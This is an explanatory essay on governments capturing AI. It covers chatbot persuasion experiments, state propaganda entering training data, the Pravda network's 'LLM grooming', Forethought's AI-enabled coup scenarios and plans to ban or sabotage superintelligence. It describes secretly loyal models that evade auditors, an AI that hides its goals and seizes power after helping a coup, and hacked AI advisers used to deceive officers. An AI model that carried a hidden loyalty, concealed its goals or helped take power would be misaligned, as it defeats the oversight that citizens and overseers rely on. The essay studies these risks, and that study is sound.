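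China's system meets much of the definition of capture. The government effectively controls what public chatbots say about politics and uses that control to protect its own position. Because it controls access to the market, it does not need to own the companies or hold the weights. The Interim Measures exempt the government's internal use of AI, but they also exempt internal use by any company or university, so the exemption is weak evidence of a special privilege. The government has shown no wish to shut the technology down, and the same rules encourage companies to develop it.

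The models don't do exactly what the state wants. The standard allows one in ten test answers to be unacceptable, and companies block some complaints that officials might have found useful. A state that relied on more capable models to write its propaganda and judge its citizens' loyalty would need their output to match its wishes much more precisely.

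## Experiments on whether AI can change what people believe

A government that controls what a model says gains political power only if the model changes what people believe or do. Researchers have tested this by paying tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with chatbots instructed to persuade them. The chatbots often changed people's opinions more than political advertising usually does, but most of the change faded within months.

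### What a nine-minute conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Their average rating afterwards was 9.4 points higher than that of a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

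Conversation worked better than reading. A 200-word message by the same model moved people by only about 7 points.

The researchers also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
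| Choosing each reply with a "reward model" (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |

The reward model is a second AI that learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, and the reward model picks one. With this method, a small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need to capture a frontier model.

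A government that wanted to use AI for political persuasion might not need to remove any safeguards. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test of several leading models on immigration and the minimum wage, the chatbots agreed to the persuasion task in every conversation.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, and accuracy suffered. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior authors, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Rand also points out that accurate claims can mislead by omission. A government could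 therefore mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, which are harder for critics to expose than lies.

Views of presidential candidates can be harder to change. In a study in Nature, Lin and colleagues had chatbots make the case for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

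*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes another test, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effects also reached double digits. Americans had heard years of argument about Trump but much less about psychedelics, which may explain the difference. If so, a government could most easily influence opinion about new or obscure events.

### Experts, petitions and the months afterwards

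AI is now more persuasive in text than trained people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with groups that included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

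Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

Governments often care more about what people do than about what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, though, and the increase in signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. A ruling party might therefore use AI to mobilise its supporters without winning over any opponents. But signing a petition is easy and safe, so the result may not apply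 to riskier actions such as joining a protest.

The effects on opinion shrink over time. In the 2025 UK study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the American election study about a third did. In the comparison with experts, which followed people for longer, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of chatbots meant to reduce hostility between parties, concludes that one conversation may not be enough for lasting change.

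This supports the objection that AI persuasion fades too quickly to give a government much power. But elections happen on known dates, so a government could focus on the final weeks before a vote. It could also repeat the message, and none of these experiments measured the effect of months of regular conversation.

### How many people might switch sides

An average shift of 10 points can occur without anyone changing sides, for example, if everyone moved from 30 to 40 on a 100-point scale. The share of people who change their voting intention is more useful here. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing theirs.

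Suppose 30 million people vote in a two-party election, and 10 million of them each have one conversation with a model that favours the ruling party. Each person who switches changes the gap between the parties by two votes. The table assumes that the number of switchers shrinks at the same rate as the average effects above, to a third of the initial number after one month and about 14% after five to ten months.

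| Time of the vote | Switchers at the US rate | Change in the gap | Switchers at the Canadian and Polish rate | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 400,000 | 2.7 points | 1,000,000 | 6.7 points |
| One month later | 133,000 | 0.9 points | 333,000 | 2.2 points |
| Five to ten months later | 56,000 | 0.4 points | 140,000 | 0.9 points |

Even the smallest of these changes could decide a very close election. But the figures are an upper bound on what one such conversation would do, because they rest on generous assumptions:

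- All 10 million people pay as much attention as paid participants.
- Everyone who changes their intention moves from the opposition to the ruling party, and would not have done so without the chatbot.
- Nobody then hears a persuasive reply from the other side.
- Nobody discounts the model's arguments because the government controls it.
- People vote as they told the researchers they would.

The bound does not cover repeated conversations or more persuasive models, either of which could have a larger effect.

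### Getting people to listen

Outside an experiment, the government would first have to get people to talk about politics with its chatbot. *How do AI models persuade?*, by AISI, the British government institute that helped run the 2025 UK study, says it is unclear whether people would have such long, detailed discussions voluntarily.

The cost of reaching people removes much of AI's advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a campaign would spend $48–$74 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A government that controlled the chatbots people already used for work or homework could avoid most of the cost of reaching them. But it would have to insert its message into conversations about other things, and a sentence or two in an answer about pensions would probably persuade fewer people than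 nine minutes of argument.

Competing sources would also weaken the effect. In a free election, the opposition could use persuasive AI too, and the two sides' efforts might partly cancel out. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides have equal access, the companies that control the models could favour one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A government that had captured those models would have the same power. If it also blocked independent news, its influence might last longer because people would hear fewer opposing arguments, but experiments in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland cannot test this.

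The experiments also don't test the effect of a chatbot withholding information. Chinese models often refuse political questions or leave out facts, and people who never learn of an event may not need to be persuaded about it.

### When people distrust the chatbot

People tend to discount information from a source they consider politically hostile. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether this applies to AI. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

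The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who read the warning argued more with the chatbot and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Distrust may therefore lead people to avoid a chatbot as well as resist it.

A more general warning also reduced persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning cut the change in political opinions by about half. Naming the position the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

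But *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce how much it persuaded them. Orchinik and Rand's warning was different because it also told people that the information might be biased. They suggest that warnings may also work differently on beliefs about facts than on political opinions.

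These experiments are only indirect evidence about state-run models, because no participant knowingly talked to a government-controlled chatbot. A government would most want to persuade its opponents, who would probably distrust such a chatbot most. Still, most of the effect remained after the warning about party bias, and about half remained after the general one. Supporters of the government might not distrust its chatbot at all.

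A government could avoid some of this distrust by influencing models that people do not associate with it.

### State media inside other people's models

Waight and colleagues found that material from Chinese state media had already entered the data developers use to train models. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long runs of matching words in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

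About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have most of the material.

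Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so the researchers tested indirectly whether it included state media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. This suggests that the material was in their training data.

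Their further-training experiment, in which 6,400 documents were enough to tilt an open model's answers, also compared government-scripted news, other state-controlled news and ordinary web documents. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on the same topics, which suggests that the exact wording matters. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered in Chinese that China "is a democratic country". A version trained on the same number of ordinary web documents still called China autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also spread to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean.

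The commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%, the level expected by chance. In a similar test with an AI judge, more capable models from the same company had a larger gap. The judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem.

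The comparison of 37 countries linked low press freedom to answers more favourable to the government. It included only countries with at least 70% of their main language's speakers, because the local press in such countries supplies much of the text in that language. In the countries with the freest media, the models' answers in the local language were about as favourable to the government as their English answers, or slightly less so.

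Waight and colleagues worry that models "launder" propaganda by separating a claim from its source. A reader who would distrust a state newspaper may accept the same claim from an American chatbot. But the researchers measured only the models' answers, not whether they changed anyone's mind. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one that was trying to persuade. Slanted information might therefore change beliefs even if the model has no instructions to persuade, though a short answer would probably have less effect than a full conversation.

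### The Pravda network

The Chinese articles probably entered the training data without anyone planning it. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, appears to be a deliberate attempt to influence chatbots, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming". It has published millions of articles, which could end up in chatbots' training data or in the results when they search the web.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about one in three answers. Sadeghi, who co-wrote that audit, says the network aims to reach the models, which then pass its claims on to users.

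A group of academics in Europe found a much smaller effect. They report in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that chatbots made false claims in only 5% of answers to their questions. Just 8% of the answers referred to Pravda websites, and most of those did so to debunk the claims. The references were mainly in answers to questions that established news outlets had barely covered. The academics concluded that the chatbots used poor sources because they lacked better ones, and that successful grooming would have left traces across many more topics.

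The academic audit is easier to check than NewsGuard's. Riddle notes that the academic researchers published a detailed description of their method and asked each model every question four times on different computers, while NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its approach. The choice of questions could also explain much of the gap, since a chatbot is more likely to repeat a false claim about an obscure Ukrainian town than one about a subject that hundreds of reporters have investigated.

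DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use for training data, along with signs that models had absorbed some of them. But an article's presence in the data does not show how much it changed a model's answers.

Both audits are consistent with the view that propaganda works best in a "data void", a subject on which searches return few reliable sources. The Pravda network has to find such gaps because independent journalists write a lot about Russia and Ukraine. A government that censors its press can create gaps about its own conduct and fill them with its own articles.

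## The report on AI-enabled coups: from controlling a model to holding power

A leader who controlled a powerful AI might not need to change what most citizens believe. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research group Forethought, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country without needing other people's cooperation.

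In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers seize power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Military coups are very rare in established democracies, but Davidson thinks executive coups are a more realistic danger there. Venezuela, for example, was a healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

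In an executive coup, the person who captures the AI takes it from the rest of the government as well as from the company that built it.

### Why rulers depend on people who can refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line did obey, so a few refusals may only delay an order. Wider refusal is harder to overcome. Davidson cites Ghana, where military rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with their rule.

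AI could change this by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If an AI that never refuses replaces eight of them, the chance that the order is carried out rises to 64%. But if the AI always refuses illegal orders, the chance falls to zero. Replacing people with AI could therefore make a coup easier or harder, depending on whose instructions the AI follows.

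### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought names three risk factors. All three depend on AI that is much more capable than the systems of early 2025 and surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking.

One risk is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. Armies and governments will probably automate to keep up with their rivals, and leaders will want AI that follows their instructions even if they aren't planning a coup. In one scenario from Forethought, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, and the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that under current US law it might be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president.

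A secret loyalty would get around any rule against this. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to create one. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later models until it reached systems the army uses. A senior official could do the same if the state controlled AI development closely enough.

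The remaining risk is that a few people get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an American worker works about 1,800, so a million copies would provide as much working time as almost five million people. Someone with sole access could use the copies for political strategy or weapons design without hiring anyone who might talk to a journalist.

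### A head of state who weakens the checks from within

Forethought illustrates an executive coup with an imagined head of state:

1. The head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gains exclusive personal access to its best systems.
2. The AI designs political messages and influence campaigns that bring the ruling party landslide victories.
3. The AI watches the population, and the government takes selected opponents to court.
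4. The AI carries out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure and makes a foreign power look responsible. The head of state declares an emergency.
5. With public opinion on their side and few checks left, the head of state dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of their own.

The middle three steps require control of information through persuasion, surveillance and concealment. Persuasion looks like the weakest of the three. In experiments, most of the effect of a single political conversation with a chatbot faded within months, so winning by a landslide would take much stronger or more sustained persuasion.

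The surveillance risk is less speculative. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, officials could search every opponent's taxes, permits and old messages for real offences. They could ignore the same offences among their supporters, and each case might still look lawful in court.

Security companies and allied intelligence services would investigate a major cyberattack, so concealment would have to fool experts, though possibly only until the emergency powers were in force.

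Information control could also work on a much smaller audience, such as the soldiers in a coup. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that these soldiers mostly want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, often by seizing a radio station and announcing victory. A minority can win this way if the majority do not realise how many others oppose the coup. Davidson thinks that secret control of 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

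In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell all of them at once that the coup has the military's support. The plotters would need to deceive thousands of officers for a few hours, which may be easier than deceiving millions of voters until an election. No experiment has tested this, and officers could still phone one another to check.

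### Facial recognition and protest in China

Police already use less capable AI for political control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They compiled a list of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial recognition companies.

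Local police bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. Simply comparing areas would therefore be misleading, because police often expect trouble in the areas that have a lot of it. The researchers avoided this problem by predicting each area's unrest from the timing of unrest elsewhere in China and from weather records, since weather affects whether people protest and police cannot control it. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

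An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of AI, a typical variation between areas and over time, cut the number of extra incidents brought by protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

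The estimate may be biased because earlier police purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random, and areas that bought more may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The reduction of a quarter is only just distinguishable from chance in the simplest version of the analysis, but clearer after adjusting for population. Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean that China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

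Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits Forethought's premise that a ruler with AI needs fewer people. But the police still needed staff to interpret the results and make arrests, and those staff could refuse.

The purchases also strengthened the industry. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. A state that buys AI for repression may therefore get better AI without taking over any company.

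### Whether anyone can build or find a hidden loyalty

In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train simple versions into models with public weights, and that auditors who can see only a model's answers do not detect them. It also mentions a frontier model in public use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that behaviour alone does not prove that anyone intended it.

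In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) argues that a coup would require an AI that has learned a secret loyalty in the form its creator intended, hides it from the developer, and is both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Banerjee thinks AI can learn such a loyalty now or will be able to soon, and that it will be capable enough to do serious harm once it can carry out AI research by itself. Whether the loyalty could stay hidden is less certain.

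Secret loyalties are in some ways easier to investigate than harmful goals that emerge by accident in training, because they have a human creator and a human beneficiary. Companies can therefore monitor the people able to create one, and auditors can test a model for loyalty to particular people. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority suspects, mostly senior officials and company leaders. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether researchers could detect and then remove a loyalty by examining a model's internal workings.

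A government can also buy models from several companies and have them check one another's work. If each of three models had an independent 10% chance of being loyal to the same plotter, the chance that all three were loyal would be 1 in 1,000. This protection fails if one company gets so far ahead that no other company's model can check its models' work, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

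### The autocrat's information problem

Repression can leave a government badly informed. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper summarized in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the data are less informative and an AI trained on that data performs worse. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace similarly argued that AI could harm autocracies by reinforcing their own fantasies. In Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell described that essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and praised Yang for testing specific hypotheses against data.

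Dictators also tend to choose badly informed advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose from falling from power, so the dictator values loyalty over competence, makes worse decisions and ends up in an information bubble. AI might weaken this trade-off, because an AI official could be both loyal and competent. But if its developers had trained it to please the leader, it might withhold bad news, as a frightened minister might.

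The information problem is real, but it seems unlikely to prevent a seizure of power. A government can train its AI partly on data from elsewhere, and *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, an article that Yang co-wrote, points out that data from democracies are useful for repressive AI in autocracies. Some tools also depend very little on the public being honest. Faces are harder to hide than opinions, so police could use facial recognition to stop a protest without understanding why people were angry. A ruler can also make terrible mistakes without losing power, as Mao's regime did when it survived the disastrous Great Leap Forward.

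### Rivals with similar models

Exclusive access is hard to get while several companies have similar models. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater when one project leads. The United States has several frontier developers, and its agencies disagreed openly over Mythos, so a president could not easily have secured sole control.

However, the number of developers matters less than whether a leader's opponents can use the developers' models. Legislators, judges and journalists with good AI could look for flaws in a false story or a dubious legal argument. A head of state could try to cut them off by deciding who gets the best systems. US officials approved OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6 one by one, but this is a weak precedent because the restriction was temporary and there is no sign that officials excluded political opponents.

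The leading developer's advantage could also grow quickly once AI automates AI research. A government could make it grow faster by merging the leading companies into one national project, as Aschenbrenner expected. Such a project could protect model weights better and reduce the pressure to race, which is a serious argument for it. Forethought accepts these benefits but would avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would leave no independent developer able to check its models, and the army would depend on one supplier.

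### An AI that keeps the power it seizes

A leader who uses AI to take over a country has to trust it. Forethought thinks people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that obviously has goals of its own. But an AI that concealed its goals might help the plotters succeed and then seize power itself.

This possibility should frighten a would-be dictator, but it gives everyone else little protection. It deters only leaders who believe their AI might betray them, and a leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office may accept the risk. The coup would also make betrayal easier, because a leader who replaces disloyal soldiers and officials with AI removes the people who might have been able to stop the AI.

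### What Mythos changes

Anthropic's Mythos makes the cyberattack in Forethought's scenario more plausible. Coups have usually needed many accomplices. If a model can do the work of a team of expert hackers, a much smaller group could shut down communications or electricity at a critical moment, and fewer people would have the chance to refuse or warn others.

Forethought also describes plotters hacking an automated army and turning it on the government, but in 2025 it judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for this. Until they are, plotters who disable an army's networks will cause disruption, but to take control they will still have to persuade soldiers to obey them.

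Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that could use it to repair important software, which is close to what Forethought had recommended a year earlier. This made an attack harder, but it also let a private company decide who could protect themselves early. Letting the president's staff choose could be worse, because a leader planning a coup could leave the legislature or the opposition parties exposed. Forethought proposes giving several independent groups access and having them monitor one another's use.

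### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought proposes rules for AI, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of access and authority. The main proposals each have a weakness:

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys the law and refuses to help create secret loyalties | AI officials or soldiers carrying out a coup | The law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis |
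| No single person commands enough military AI for a coup | A head of state or general using an automated army | Leaders may demand direct command in a war |
| Several independent developers supply military AI | One secret loyalty spreading through the army | One developer may be far ahead of the others |
| Independent auditors examine models, training data and code | Secret loyalties | Auditors may know less than the developer |
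| Legislators from all major parties, auditors and others share access to powerful AI | Exclusive access | More people can misuse dangerous abilities |

The rule that AI should obey the law is hard to apply when two authorities each claim that the other is acting illegally, because somebody has to decide which one the AI should believe. An AI that followed the intentions of the people who wrote its rules would give those people enormous power. One that deferred to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. One that relied on its own judgment might accept a clever loophole. Forethought does not choose among these options, but recommends testing models on a very large number of difficult cases before anyone relies on them.

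Military commanders may also resist safeguards against coups, which would sometimes require an autonomous weapon to refuse an order that a commander insists is legal. The Pentagon excluded Claude partly because it feared the model would refuse orders in combat.

A powerful leader could try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought replies that a leader would find some of them difficult to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed that contracts offer limited protection, because the Pentagon could punish the company and turn to other suppliers. The NSA, which had no ready substitute for Mythos, was more flexible. Contract terms therefore protect the public best when the government has no good alternative, which is also when a single developer has the most power.

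Other safeguards may have more support inside the government. In June, Trump directed national security agencies to buy from several suppliers, as Forethought proposed, though a law would be more durable.

Forethought also argues that many people who would seize power given an easy opportunity would never work for years to create one. Safeguards that a determined leader could dismantle could still stop these opportunists. Politicians and executives also all have a selfish reason to support limits now, because none of them can be sure who will control the most powerful AI in a few years.

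## Plans that rely on governments to stop a dangerous AI

Politicians and executives might agree to limit one another's use of AI, but they have an even stronger selfish reason to stop an AI that nobody can control, because it would threaten them too. This is the best argument against expecting governments to capture such an AI, and it does not require them to be wise or kind. Some writers have proposed plans that rely on this motive, including an international ban and a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects.

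### A ban that would bind governments too

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that both companies and governments should be banned from research and development that leads towards AI smarter than humans. They think that anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would lose control of it, and that it would then kill everyone.

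The ban would work mainly by controlling chips. The book suggests that, without international monitoring, nobody should own more computing power than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 provide. Larger collections of chips would go to sites that inspectors from several countries could watch. Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more efficient or powerful.

They want to restrict research as well as chips because better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. For example, a training run that takes 100 days on 100,000 chips would take about 3,400 years on eight. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds every year, then within nine years eight chips could finish the job in 100 days, and inspectors would have to search ordinary homes and offices.

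Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe several ways to monitor chips. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but a worldwide ban would need similar tools:

- Records: sellers need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and buyers report every resale or move.
- Inspections: officials visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras show whether the declared chips are still there, and satellites look for undeclared sites.
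- Location checks: a chip measures how long signals take to travel from several known points, which gives its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. It can then switch itself off in the wrong country.
- Permission: a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a coded authorisation.
- Connection limits: a chip links only to approved chips, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large cluster.

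Hendrycks and colleagues expect the controls built into chips to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, but not to be perfect.

Yudkowsky and Soares think states would comply with a treaty because a country that secretly built superintelligence would die along with everyone else. They rely on force to stop leaders who disagree, so countries that had signed the treaty would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre, even at the risk of war. This would be very dangerous if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power.

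Only leaders who share the belief have the selfish motive, and others could still prefer capture, as in the earlier calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking. The NSA's use of Mythos supports this objection, but the objection is weaker against a ban with inspections and penalties. They also say that a treaty would be unenforceable without verification, but their own methods for tracking chips would provide some verification.

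### Who would control the chips

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who fear what states would do with a ban. They argue that governments already prohibit dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. One more ban would add little to the power of the state, though it would greatly affect the AI industry. A ban imposed soon would hardly affect ordinary people, because frontier AI still requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. The ban would also prohibit governments from building superintelligence.

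That last point counts against capture, but the ban would cover only the development of smarter AI. Unless the treaty also limited existing models, a government could keep using them to read citizens' messages or to decide what chatbots tell the public. China could keep its current rules on chatbots without breaking the ban.

Critics of strict chip controls think the comparison with nuclear weapons understates how much power the controlling authority would have. Uranium has few uses in large quantities, so inspectors can follow it to the reactor and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything, including medical research, translation and film-making. An inspector may need to see what someone is computing to find out whether they are training a forbidden model. No known technical method identifies only the dangerous uses and keeps nearly all the others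 private.

The permission system would be especially easy to abuse. Whoever issued the authorisations could refuse to renew them for an opposition party, a university or a foreign rival. If most people got their information through AI, the authority could silence an independent service without changing any model's answers. Critics also worry that a would-be dictator could more easily take over such an authority while democratic institutions are weak.

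How seriously to take these dangers depends on how dangerous AI would be without a ban. Suppose a ban would cut the chance of human extinction from 30% to 10% but add a 5% chance of permanent dictatorship. The ban would be worthwhile unless dictatorship were more than four times as bad as extinction. If it added the same risk of dictatorship but cut the chance of extinction only from 2% to 1%, it would be worthwhile only if dictatorship were less than a fifth as bad as extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction by default if anyone builds superintelligence, so they accept a risk that would look reckless to someone who thinks disaster unlikely.

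A treaty could divide the power to switch off chips, for example by requiring several rival governments to agree first. This would make political abuse harder but enforcement slower. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre's code on site and report only whether the operator was following the rules. They call this speculative, and governments would have to trust the inspecting AI.

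### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), proposes that each state threaten to wreck any rival project that could give one country control of the world. The three do not expect states to trust one another. They call their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first.

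A state that races to build superintelligence may lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or may keep control and dominate every other country. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to disable the project before it is complete. A state that expects this has much less reason to begin. Unlike the case for a ban, this argument does not depend on officials believing that an AI could escape human control. Officials who see superintelligence as an obedient weapon have just as much reason to stop a rival from getting it.

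Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

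They doubt that a state could protect its project. Missiles can destroy any data centre above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

Hackers who can corrupt a rival's model weights may also be able to copy them, so a government that sets out to sabotage an AI could capture it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues think American companies could not keep out the best foreign spies without crippling their own research. A double-digit percentage of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. The plan might therefore prevent anyone from completing a superintelligence but still spread the models that came closest.

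Deterrence requires rivals to notice a project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, because one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a spy who can read researchers' messages may still not know how close they are to superintelligence, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in a 2025 article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

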